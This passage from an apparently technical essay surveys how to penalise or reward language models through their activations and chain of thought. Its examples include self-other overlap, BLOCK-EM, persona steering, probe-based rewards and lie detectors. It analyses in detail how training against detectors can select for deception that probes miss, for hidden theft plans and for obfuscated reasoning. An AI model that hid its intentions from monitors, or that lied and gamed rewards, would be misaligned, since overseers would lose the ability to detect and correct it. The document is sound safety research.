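When K1 is in the reward, the update to each token also depends on divergence later in the text. The model can therefore learn to avoid an opening sentence that would lead it into passages where it departs from the reference. A penalty on each token in the loss changes the model's probabilities within those passages but doesn't teach it to avoid them, just as the agent with the penalty in its loss keeps going to room A.

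The KL penalty also works in supervised fine-tuning, where it is added to the loss because there is no reward. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) used it to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow training on narrow harmful data. It was quite effective, but the models did poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required them to behave very differently than before, because the penalty grows with the amount of change, whether good or bad.

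### Paying for information

A third kind of charge is for the information an agent takes from its observations. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, trained agents that pay for each bit. An encoder $\phi$ turns the state $s$ into an internal representation $z$, and a predictor $m$ guesses the next representation from the current one and the action. The agent's reward becomes

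$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the price per bit if the logarithms are in base 2. If the encoder gives the new representation a probability of 0.8 and the predictor gave it 0.2, the agent pays for $\log_2(0.8/0.2) = 2$ bits. If the predictor also gave it 0.8, the agent pays nothing. Curiosity rewards an agent for going where its predictions fail, and this charge does the opposite.

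The algorithm puts the penalty in both the loss and the reward. The optimiser changes the encoder and the predictor so that they agree more often. The penalty also counts towards the return, so the agent learns to go where prediction is easy. In a driving simulation, agents with a tight information budget overtook fewer cars. When they had to stay in their lane, they left a larger gap to the car in front. An agent within 15 metres of another car used more bits per observation, and agents with a tight budget avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind.

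Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with others on a simulated walking task, all at the same information rate of 0.3 bits per observation. Their method achieved a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a method that used a recurrent network. Two methods that compressed each observation separately each achieved about 530, although one of them also included the information penalty in the reward. Including the penalty in the reward was therefore not enough on this task, and the ability to predict the next representation apparently mattered a great deal.

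The resulting agents coped better with missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery floors. The main drawback is that agents with few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for. They may also explore poorly, since the most informative places can be the hardest to predict.

This penalty would target the careful thief more selectively than a penalty on activity. The honest plan requires no information about observers, while the careful plan depends on whether anyone is watching. If somebody is watching half the time, finding out takes 1 bit, and a penalty above 1 point per bit makes honesty the better plan. If somebody is watching 90 percent of the time, the careful plan requires an average of 0.469 bits, but its advantage is only 0.2 points, so a penalty above 0.43 points per bit is enough. The reckless plan requires no information either, but the penalty for observed theft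 already makes it unprofitable.

The penalty still depends on how much information the agent uses, not on whether it is dishonest. An honest agent that has to find the shopkeeper in order to pay needs the same information as the thief. And a thief who has learned that the shop is always empty at noon can predict this and incur almost no penalty.

### Losses on chosen activations

A designer who wants to penalise dishonesty itself has to decide which activations to penalise. LDIFS, one of the methods Kaczér and colleagues compare, avoids that decision by adding to the loss the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the original model at every fifth layer. The penalty grows with the size of the change, wherever in those layers it occurs.

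*Self-other overlap* training penalizes the difference between a language model's activations on prompts about itself and on matching prompts about someone else. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy, which has found that unusually altruistic people show more similar brain responses to their own distress and other people's. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the matching prompt, a burglar called Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. The loss was the mean squared difference between the model's activations at one layer on the two prompts.

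In the test, both the model and Bob want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Deception before training | With an instruction to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
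| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The two larger models lost a little general ability, with scores on a conversation test falling from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5. Mistral's score hardly changed. Carauleanu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still tell Bob's point of view from their own. Accuracy on one such test stayed at 100 percent for the two smaller models and fell to 95.2 percent for the largest.

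The training prompts closely resemble the test, and in both prompts of a pair the helpful answer is the room with the valuable object. The models may have learned to name that room whenever somebody asks about it, without becoming more honest in other situations. The larger models also almost entirely stopped deceiving in a treasure hunt that the training prompts didn't cover, which suggests that they learned something broader, but Mistral still deceived 99.7 percent of the time there. The internal evidence is also mixed, since the difference between the two kinds of prompt shrank across Gemma's attention layers but not across its feedforward layers.

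In a second experiment, which used reinforcement learning, a blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent followed it. The blue agent earned reward for luring the red one to the false landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues kept this reward and added a loss on the difference between the blue agent's activations when the red agent was in view and when it was out of view. Another term kept the blue agent's movements close to its earlier ones. After this training, the blue agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

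This has a simple explanation that doesn't involve honesty. If the blue agent's activations are the same whether or not the red agent is in view, its movements can't depend on the red agent, so it can't lure the red agent anywhere. The loss would have removed the perception the blue agent needs to steal carefully, but not its preference for stealing unobserved.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose activations by testing their effect on the model's behavior. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into tens of thousands of features, only some of which are active on a given input. They compared an ordinary model with one that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and looked for features whose activity had changed. They kept a feature only if strengthening the change made the ordinary model misbehave and reversing it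 made the misaligned model behave better.

During new training runs, they penalised these features only for moving further in the harmful direction than in the original model. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

$$\max\big(0,\; z_\theta - z_{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

where $z$ is the feature's activity. If the original activity is 1, a rise to 1.5 costs 0.25 and a fall to 0.8 costs nothing. An ordinary L2 penalty would charge for both values.

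With a strong penalty, broad misalignment fell by 93 percent on average across six kinds of harmful training data, although the features came from the financial data alone. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task, giving bad advice in one field, fell by 4.1 percent. The penalty therefore had to keep the harmful behavior from spreading without removing it from that field. It is much closer to a penalty on content than any penalty based on the size of activations is.

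But misalignment came back when training continued for long enough. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose. To see why this is possible, suppose one feature is active whenever the errand-running agent forms a careful theft plan, and the designer penalises that feature in the loss. Careful theft still earns more reward than honesty, so the gradient's behaviour term still reinforces it. The direct term only makes the feature less active. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty and still get the higher reward by representing the plan in some other way.

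Concept ablation during fine-tuning is a related method that uses no penalty. The designer removes the part of the activations along a chosen direction. For example, if the first coordinate represents the unwanted concept, an activation of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. Training then can't lower the loss by using that coordinate, but it can still use others.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

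In preventative steering, the designer adds a *persona vector*, which represents an unwanted trait, to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues compute this vector as the average difference between the model's activations when it answers under an instruction to be evil and when it answers under an instruction to be helpful.

Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when the activation along this direction is 2. Without steering, the optimiser changes the weights until they produce 2. If the designer adds 2 from outside, the weights don't need to change, and the activation returns to 0 when the designer stops adding the vector. If the designer adds only 1, the optimiser changes the weights to produce the other 1. The designer chose what the direction means, but steering removes the benefit of learning the trait instead of penalising the model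 for having it.

A persona vector may change more than the trait it is named for. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at various strengths. At the highest strength, the Llama model trained on hallucination data still hallucinated at a rate of 94.6 percent, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test fell from 61 to 22 percent. On the two Qwen models, that share fell from 72 to 4 percent and from 91 to 6 percent, and hallucination again fell much less.

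Those changes made the models safer, perhaps partly by undoing damage from the hallucination data, which had weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On the Llama model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on one test, but compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so a designer who checked only those would have missed the changes in safety. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

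Kaczér and colleagues found that steering with an evil vector was very effective at preventing broad misalignment in supervised training, but made it harder for models to learn a narrow harmful task. In reinforcement learning, it could stop them from learning the task at all. One likely reason is that a model in reinforcement learning has to produce its own attempts, and if the added vector spoils them, the reward has few good attempts to reinforce. *VSPO* (2026) instead uses steering to vary a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so that training can use the differences to shape the model's behaviour.

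The best method overall in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison changed the training data and put no penalty on activations. It mixed ordinary, well-behaved examples into the harmful data, leaving out refusals and choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This prevented most of the broad misalignment while still letting the models learn both harmless tasks and the narrow harmful ones.

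## Rewards read from activations by a detector

Ustaomeroglu and Qu put their penalty on misaligned features in the loss, so the optimiser could follow the penalty's gradient and change the features directly. A designer can instead have a detector compute a reward from the activations. This closely resembles Byrnes's picture of the rat, in which a small learned system reads the neocortex and helps to set the reward.

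### From labelled examples to a reward

Suppose the designer of the errand-running agent wants to penalise plans to steal. She records the agent's activations on several hundred errands, finds out what the agent was planning each time, and labels each record "honest" or "theft". She then fits a probe, usually a logistic regression or something not much larger:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

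Here $h$ is the list of activations at one place in the network, and $p$ is the estimated probability that they belong to a theft plan. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high on the theft records and low on the honest ones. With only two activations, the fit might give $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A theft plan with activations $(2, 0.5)$ then scores $\sigma(2.5) = 0.92$, and an honest plan with activations $(0.5, 1)$ scores $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$.

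During training, the probe scores the agent's activations on every errand, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward. If the penalty is 3 times the score, the theft plan loses 2.77 points, but the honest plan also loses 0.81. The designer can spare honest plans by setting a threshold and subtracting the full 3 points only when the score is above it.

Her threshold determines how many thefts the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) fitted a logistic regression to activations from the middle layer of a language model to detect lies. The detector caught about 68 percent of lies when they allowed a false alarm on one in 1,000 truthful answers, and about 91 percent when they allowed one in 100.

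A score used this way acts only through the behaviour term of the policy gradient. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review posted on LessWrong in July, reports that Taufeeque and colleagues proved this for the policy-gradient methods now used on language models. Training can still change the activations through shared weights. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) lists as an open question how much this restriction protects a probe.

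### The live model and a frozen copy

The designer also has to decide whose activations the probe reads. It can read the model in training, with its current weights $\theta$, or a copy that keeps the original weights $\theta_0$ and reads what the model in training wrote:

$$r_{\text{live}} = g\big(f_\theta(\text{text})\big), \qquad r_{\text{frozen}} = g\big(f_{\theta_0}(\text{text})\big)$$

The function $f$ turns a text into activations, and $g$ turns activations into a reward. If the activations come from a frozen copy of the model, the reward depends only on the text. Two models that write the same text get the same reward, whatever happened inside them. This is therefore a reward on behaviour, even though it is computed from the frozen copy's activations.

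Suppose the careful thief notices an observer, pays, and reports "bought flour, paid 2 coins". A frozen copy that reads this report will produce activations typical of an ordinary purchase. A probe on the live model could read the activations from when the agent was still planning to steal.

For any given weights $\theta$, a live probe also gives a fixed score to a fixed text, because the text and the weights determine the activations. As training changes $\theta$, the live score for the same text can drift, while the frozen score stays the same. Freezing the copy therefore protects the reward from changes inside the model, but it also prevents the probe from detecting them.

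Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that many earlier experiments with probes in training, including the best-known one, used a frozen copy.

### Teaching a model to take back false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) trained a language model to correct its own factual errors. Checking a claim in a long answer requires a search for evidence, which is expensive, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of such checks. However, a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model can't report it reliably in words. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran a set of these checks once, trained probes to predict the results from the model's activations, and used the probes' outputs as the reward.

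The model was Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. It answered questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and labelled each one with the help of web search. Four probes learned from such labels:

- The localisation probe marks which words belong to a single claim.
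- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws the claim.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction identifies the error and replaces it with something true.

When the classification probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt, chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a passage doing so. The retraction probe scores retractions, and the correction probe scores corrections. The original Gemma also judges in writing whether the passage is legible and on topic, and the reward is the product of the three scores. A readable correction might earn $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A garbled one with the same probe score and a legibility of 0.1 would earn less than 0.1, so the model can't get a high reward for unreadable text that scores well on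 the probe.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. To keep the model from only retracting, Prasad and colleagues added a constraint that pushed it towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. They trained the model for 360 steps.

The probes that set the reward ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so by the distinction above, *Features as Rewards* rewards behaviour. It rewards Gemma for writing passages that the probes, using the frozen copy's activations, score as good corrections or retractions, not for being uncertain or knowing that it is wrong.

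False claims on held-out questions fell by 58 percent overall. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, and Gemma then made fewer errors in the rest. A further 13 were corrected or retracted, which leaves 42.

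Training accounts for only part of the 58 percent reduction, which also depends on a step in which Gemma writes 32 versions of each correction or retraction and the reward probes help to choose the best. When the corrections were not inserted into the answer, the reduction was 31 percent. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, reports that the untrained model already achieved a 24.9 percent reduction from reading inserted corrections. The 10 percent is the change in what Gemma does without any help.

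The classification probe caught only 56 percent of the trained model's false claims. Of those, Gemma corrected 22 percent and properly retracted 36 percent.

Prasad and colleagues checked several ways the improvement could be illusory. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it was not avoiding errors by saying less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the two models and chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, apart from a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The probes also outperformed a simpler judge, Gemma's ratings of its own corrections in words. When the system used those ratings to pick the best of 256, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when it used the probes.

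They estimate that using Gemini with web search as the source of reward for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost $3,818.

Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the evaluation can share mistakes in the labels, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, and the corrections selected with them were equally good. The finished system therefore needs only one model. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. But the reward had never depended on the trained model's activations, so training did not reward changing them. Prasad and colleagues write that further optimisation might still teach the model to evade the probes.

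### When a lie detector made models honest

Cundy and Gleave built an experiment in which lying could be rewarded. They created 65,000 conversations in which an assistant knows certain facts and someone asks about them. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has a truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts.

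Cundy and Gleave assumed that most labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. They used a lie detector, trained on 5 percent of the conversations, to provide the alert. Simulated labellers chose between answers according to fixed values: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a detected lie. They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 percent of the time. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models on the labels.

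The payoffs happen to match those in the theft example, where careful theft is worth 2, honesty is worth 1, and theft with a penalty of 3 is worth −1.

Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label answers that were already in the dataset, based on the original model's activations on those answers. So this was also a reward on behaviour. Three conditions determined whether the models became honest.

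The share of lies that the detector caught mattered most when models trained with GRPO, the algorithm that reinforces a model's own best answers. The training method mattered as well. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and gives the model no chance to try out new ones, produced fairly honest models even with weaker detectors:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Lies told by the trained model |
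|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The remaining condition was the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, GRPO produced mostly models that lied when the penalty was weak, and the rate of lying approached zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. With a detector that caught about 90 percent, the penalty made much less difference.

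The paper recommends detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, training methods that limit exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and a separate detector to check the result. The strong penalty may be hard to adopt in practice, because developers of reasoning models now tend to use weak ones. The experiment used one dataset, and the Llama models had already learned to be honest before it began.

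Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar in programming tasks where the model could cheat. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, raising the KL penalty and the detector's penalty made honest outcomes much more likely in all four models they studied. When both penalties were high enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models that had never had a reason to cheat.

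The GRPO results contain a puzzle. If the detector catches a fraction $q$ of lies at random, a lie is worth on average

$$2(1 - q) - q = 2 - 3q$$

which is less than the truth as soon as $q$ exceeds one third. Yet the models mostly lied until the detector caught at least 70 percent. The average would settle the matter only if every lie were equally likely to be caught.

### Selecting for what the detector misses

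Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized the general problem in 2022 as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

The theft example shows both parts. Suppose honesty is worth 1 and the agent can form the careful plan in two ways. With a penalty of 3, the form that the probe catches 90 percent of the time is worth $2 - 0.9 \times 3 = -0.7$, and the form that it catches only 10 percent of the time is worth $2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.7$.

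Let the agent start with the honest plan half the time, the easily caught form 45 percent of the time and the other form 5 percent. The probe then catches 82 percent of all theft plans, which looks good. The average reward is 0.27. If each plan has its own parameter, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities, the push on a plan is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average:

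| Plan | Reward | Push at the start | Push after the easily caught form has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Theft, caught 90% of the time | −0.7 | −0.44 | – |
| Theft, caught 10% of the time | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

At first, honesty gains five times as fast as the hidden theft, because most of the plans that escape the penalty are honest. The last column assumes that the agent has dropped the easily caught form of theft and is honest 90 percent of the time. The average reward is then 1.07, which is more than honesty earns, so training begins to favour theft again. A designer who stopped training early would have a fairly honest agent. This may partly explain why a strong pull towards the reference model helped Cundy and Gleave.

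A bigger penalty helps only if the probe still flags hidden theft at a higher rate than honest plans. Suppose it flags 10 percent of hidden thefts and 5 percent of honest plans. With a penalty of $P$, the expected reward is $1 - 0.05P$ for honesty and $2 - 0.1P$ for hidden theft, so honesty is better once $P$ exceeds 20. If the probe also flagged 10 percent of honest plans, no penalty would be large enough.

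Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, raised a second objection in 2025. He calls training on what interpretability tools reveal "The Most Forbidden Technique", because people use those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. In the example, half of the errands involve a theft plan at the start, and the probe flags 41 errands in 100. If training continues until the agent always forms the hidden plan, the probe flags 10 in 100. Someone who relied on the probe would think the training had worked, even though theft had doubled.

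Experiments support the general worry. When Wong and colleagues used probes on the model being trained, plain penalties mostly failed to stop the misbehaviour, though redesigned penalties partly helped.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's objection for language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), he calls the argument simple and "100% right", then describes a design that he thinks escapes it.

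His example is again the brain, which in his account turns the belief that a distant friend is suffering into a negative reward. Byrnes asks why this arrangement doesn't teach people to hide the belief from whatever reads it. His answer is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a deliberately simple model, desires are a linear function of beliefs:

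$$V = d \cdot b$$

The beliefs $b$ describe a thought or plan, and the weights $d$ determine how appealing it is. Prediction errors change how the brain forms $b$, while rewards change only $d$. Byrnes writes that "The loop doesn't close" because the detector reads $b$ and contributes to the reward, but the reward doesn't change $b$.

In the shop, the agent's belief that a theft leaves the shopkeeper one bag of flour short also helps it predict what will be on the shelf tomorrow. If the agent made that belief less accurate to avoid a penalty, its predictions would get worse. The penalty can make the theft less appealing, but it can't remove the agent's knowledge of what theft is, because only prediction trains that belief.

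The policy gradient in Byrnes's design has no direct term. It also can't act indirectly through shared weights, because beliefs and desires have no weights in common. Pathak's curious agents already separate their forward model from their policy in this way. A language model has no such separation, because it uses the same weights to predict the next word and to choose it.

On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the agent's beliefs already include two ways to deceive, one that triggers the alarm and a second that doesn't. Prediction gives the agent no reason to invent the second. But if the second occurs by chance, it escapes the penalty, and the agent will choose it more often. An agent might also learn to avoid the alarm gradually, through plans that are each slightly less likely than the last to trigger it.

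The same is true in the table above, where the hidden theft gains only because the agent already forms it 5 percent of the time. Separating beliefs from desires removes the pressure to create hidden thoughts but not the pressure to choose among thoughts the agent already has, and an agent with a good world model may have many.

Byrnes still thinks the design is "much less obviously doomed" than doing the same with a language model. In a reply to a commenter, he says he doesn't think the arrangement is all that robust even in people. He offers no experiment, and his evidence from human compassion is indirect.

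A commenter proposed trying this with gradient routing, a method that masks gradients so that a given training signal changes only chosen parts of a network. The detector's reward could then update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that it isn't clear whether a language model has such parameters, or how to build one that does without making it less capable. If the method worked, it would give a language model the separation that Byrnes wants, and his correction would apply to that model as well. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire names gradient routing as one of its inspirations, but nobody in this discussion reports having tested it with a detector's reward.

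### The price of hiding a thought

The example assumes that the hidden theft works as well as the detectable one, but it may not. If the agent also uses its idea of the shopkeeper to find the counter, count its change and predict the stock, then representing that idea in an unusual way could make the agent worse at these tasks. If the agent loses $c$ points per errand as a result, the hidden theft is worth $1.7 - c$, and honesty is better when $c$ exceeds 0.7.

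On this view, the harm from training against a detector depends on how much easier it is for the model to encode the thought differently than to give up the behaviour. A detector offers little protection if it reads a single direction in activation space that nothing else depends on, and more if it reads a representation that the model needs for most of its work.

Nanda makes a similar argument about training methods in general. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. The detector has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on a task. If there is also an honest way to do well, defeating the detector only has to be harder than learning to be honest. Goodfire calls this "not fighting backprop".

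The July review uses the idea to explain why experiments disagree. In *Features as Rewards*, an honest policy was easy to find, since a model can state what it knows and withdraw the rest. An experiment by Gupta and Jenner had worse results. It rewarded the same behaviour that the probe detected, so no honest policy could score well. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their models, their tasks and their use of a frozen copy. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by varying only how much a model loses by encoding a thought differently.

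### Training the detector again

If a probe goes out of date, the designer can refit it to the model's current activations, say every 100 steps. The refitted probe would easily detect the hidden theft once the designer had labelled some examples of it.

Nanda worries more about repeatedly replacing the probe during training than about keeping the same one throughout. A model that has learned to evade one fixed probe can probably still be read by another, so an auditor can train a new one afterwards. If the designer keeps replacing the probe, training pushes the model to become hard to probe in general, and eventually no probe may work. He admits that replacing the probe is also the approach most likely to change the model's behaviour.

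A commenter objected that a model whose representations shifted once, but stayed readable to a new probe, may do the same again, so each replacement of the probe carries the same risk as before. Nanda replied that the pressure adds up.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested part of this by retraining their probes during training, which made little difference to how honest the models became. They also fitted a new probe after reinforcement learning had taught a model to cheat on programming tasks, and it separated cheating from honest solutions perfectly. This is encouraging for auditors, but it covers only one obvious kind of cheating and doesn't show what would happen after hundreds of probe replacements, which is what Nanda fears.

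### Keeping some detectors out of training

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that Mowshowitz's rule is too broad, because every method of training for good behaviour uses some imperfect measure of it, whether that measure is based on a model's answers or its activations. Following Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, the review argues that developers may train on a measure if they keep other measures out of training to check the model, and those measures don't fail in the same cases.

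Suppose a second probe catches every form of theft 90 percent of the time, including the form that the training probe catches only 10 percent of the time. If training produces an agent that always forms the hidden plan, the second probe still catches it 90 percent of the time. A second probe with the same weakness as the training probe would catch it only 10 percent of the time and be no use as a check. The review recommends holding back probes that were trained on other data or read other layers, but says that researchers don't yet know how far such probes fail together. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats it as a central open question whether anyone can train against probes and still detect the behaviour afterwards.

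The review also cites a 2025 benchmark in which a penalty from a probe with about 80 percent accuracy eliminated cheating in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. Wong and colleagues later reported less favourable results.

In the comments under Nanda's post, one reader defended the stricter rule. The reader argued that people who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations, but have nothing left to check once they train on activations too. The same reader expected companies to adopt any method that seems to work unless somebody first proves that it hides misbehaviour, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that there are many tools for reading activations, and that one may still work when another fails. Goodfire likewise proposes to train with one set of interpretability techniques and test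 with another.

Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in audits of new models as experimental. His doubts weaken Mowshowitz's complaint for now, but also the case for using such detectors as rewards.

A live detector would be most useful for a model that behaves well only because it is being watched, a harder case than any these experiments tested. False claims about history, lies that contradict the facts in a prompt, and programs that cheat on their tests are all visible in the model's output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment, found that probes contributed little where the output already revealed the fault. The subtler faults, for which a probe would have helped most, almost never arose in training. To test the harder case, researchers would need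 a model that forms a plan, leaves no sign of it in its output, and has a reason to carry it out later.

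## Rewards on written reasoning

The chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It can be read without a probe, and a reward can depend on it as easily as on the answer. Each token is formally an action, but the model also uses the text to plan, so rewarding the text is close to Byrnes's idea of rewarding a plan.

### A thought made of actions

Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a model can write down an intermediate result and use it much later. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that standard architectures can't reason at length without writing the steps out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares written reasoning with the model's activations. Both may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention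 to misbehave, and both can omit part of the process that led to the answer.

A reward that reads only the answer still trains the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. Because the tokens are sampled actions, the policy gradient has only a behaviour term:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

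The first term in the brackets reinforces the reasoning that came before a good answer. Suppose a model checks its work half the time, and checking raises its chance of a right answer from 0.4 to 0.8. If the probability of checking is a logistic function of one parameter, the gradient for that parameter is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.4) = 0.1$. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

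*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in this way. The model earned reward only for correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Its score on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its reasoning grew steadily longer. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" became much more common after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the permitted length at about step 8,200, which may have contributed to this increase.

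Suppose the agent in the theft example writes out its plan before going to the shop. If the only penalty is for observed theft, the careful plan earns 2 and the honest plan earns 1, so training reinforces notes such as "see whether anyone is watching, then take the flour". Writing this down does not lower the agent's reward, and anyone who reads the notes can see what it is doing.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays this informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that reasoning can become misleading even when the monitor used in training sees only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise the habit to its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, and the first term in the brackets then reinforces that reasoning,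 as it would any earlier action that led to reward.

### Language and length

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one line of reasoning, which made it hard to read. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

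If English is the target language and 180 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The model mixed languages steadily more during training without the reward, but its language stayed consistent with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and slightly reduced performance in coding. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

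A penalty on length has a more direct effect on how well a model thinks. The theory of *metareasoning* treats how long to think as a decision in its own right. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Nicholas Hay, Stuart Russell and colleagues treat each computation as an action that carries a penalty but makes a better choice possible. The agent should stop when further computation would no longer improve its choice enough to justify the penalty.

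Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each step of reasoning costs a fixed amount:

| Steps of reasoning | Chance of a right answer | Net reward at 0.06 per step | Net reward at 0.12 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

With no penalty, the model should take all three steps, which gives it 85 percent accuracy. With a penalty of 0.06 per step, it should stop after two steps, which lowers its accuracy to 80 percent. With a penalty of 0.12, it should stop after one, which lowers its accuracy to 70 percent. The penalty shortens the reasoning without reducing accuracy only if the steps it removes were useless.

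On some problems, reasoning steps bring no benefit until the last one. Suppose the chance of a right answer stays at 0.1 for two steps and jumps to 0.9 after the third. With a penalty of 0.12 per step, taking all three is worth $0.9 - 0.36 = 0.54$, far more than the 0.1 from answering at once. An agent that judged each step only by its immediate benefit would never begin. Reinforcement learning can find the longer solution because it credits early steps with the final result, but only if the model sometimes tries all three steps.

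Length also affects how much an overseer can learn from the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. Penalising length to save computing power may therefore make a model harder to oversee.

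### Feedback on how people plan

Psychologists have used metareasoning to teach people to plan. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve People's Planning Strategies* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues gave participants a game in which they chose a route through a network of locations. Each location had a hidden reward, which participants could pay to reveal before moving. An automated tutor calculated which locations were worth inspecting and gave feedback each time a participant chose to inspect a location or stop inspecting.

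In this game, people who practised with this feedback on their planning improved more than people trained by conventional methods. The improvement carried over to a harder task and lasted beyond the training session.

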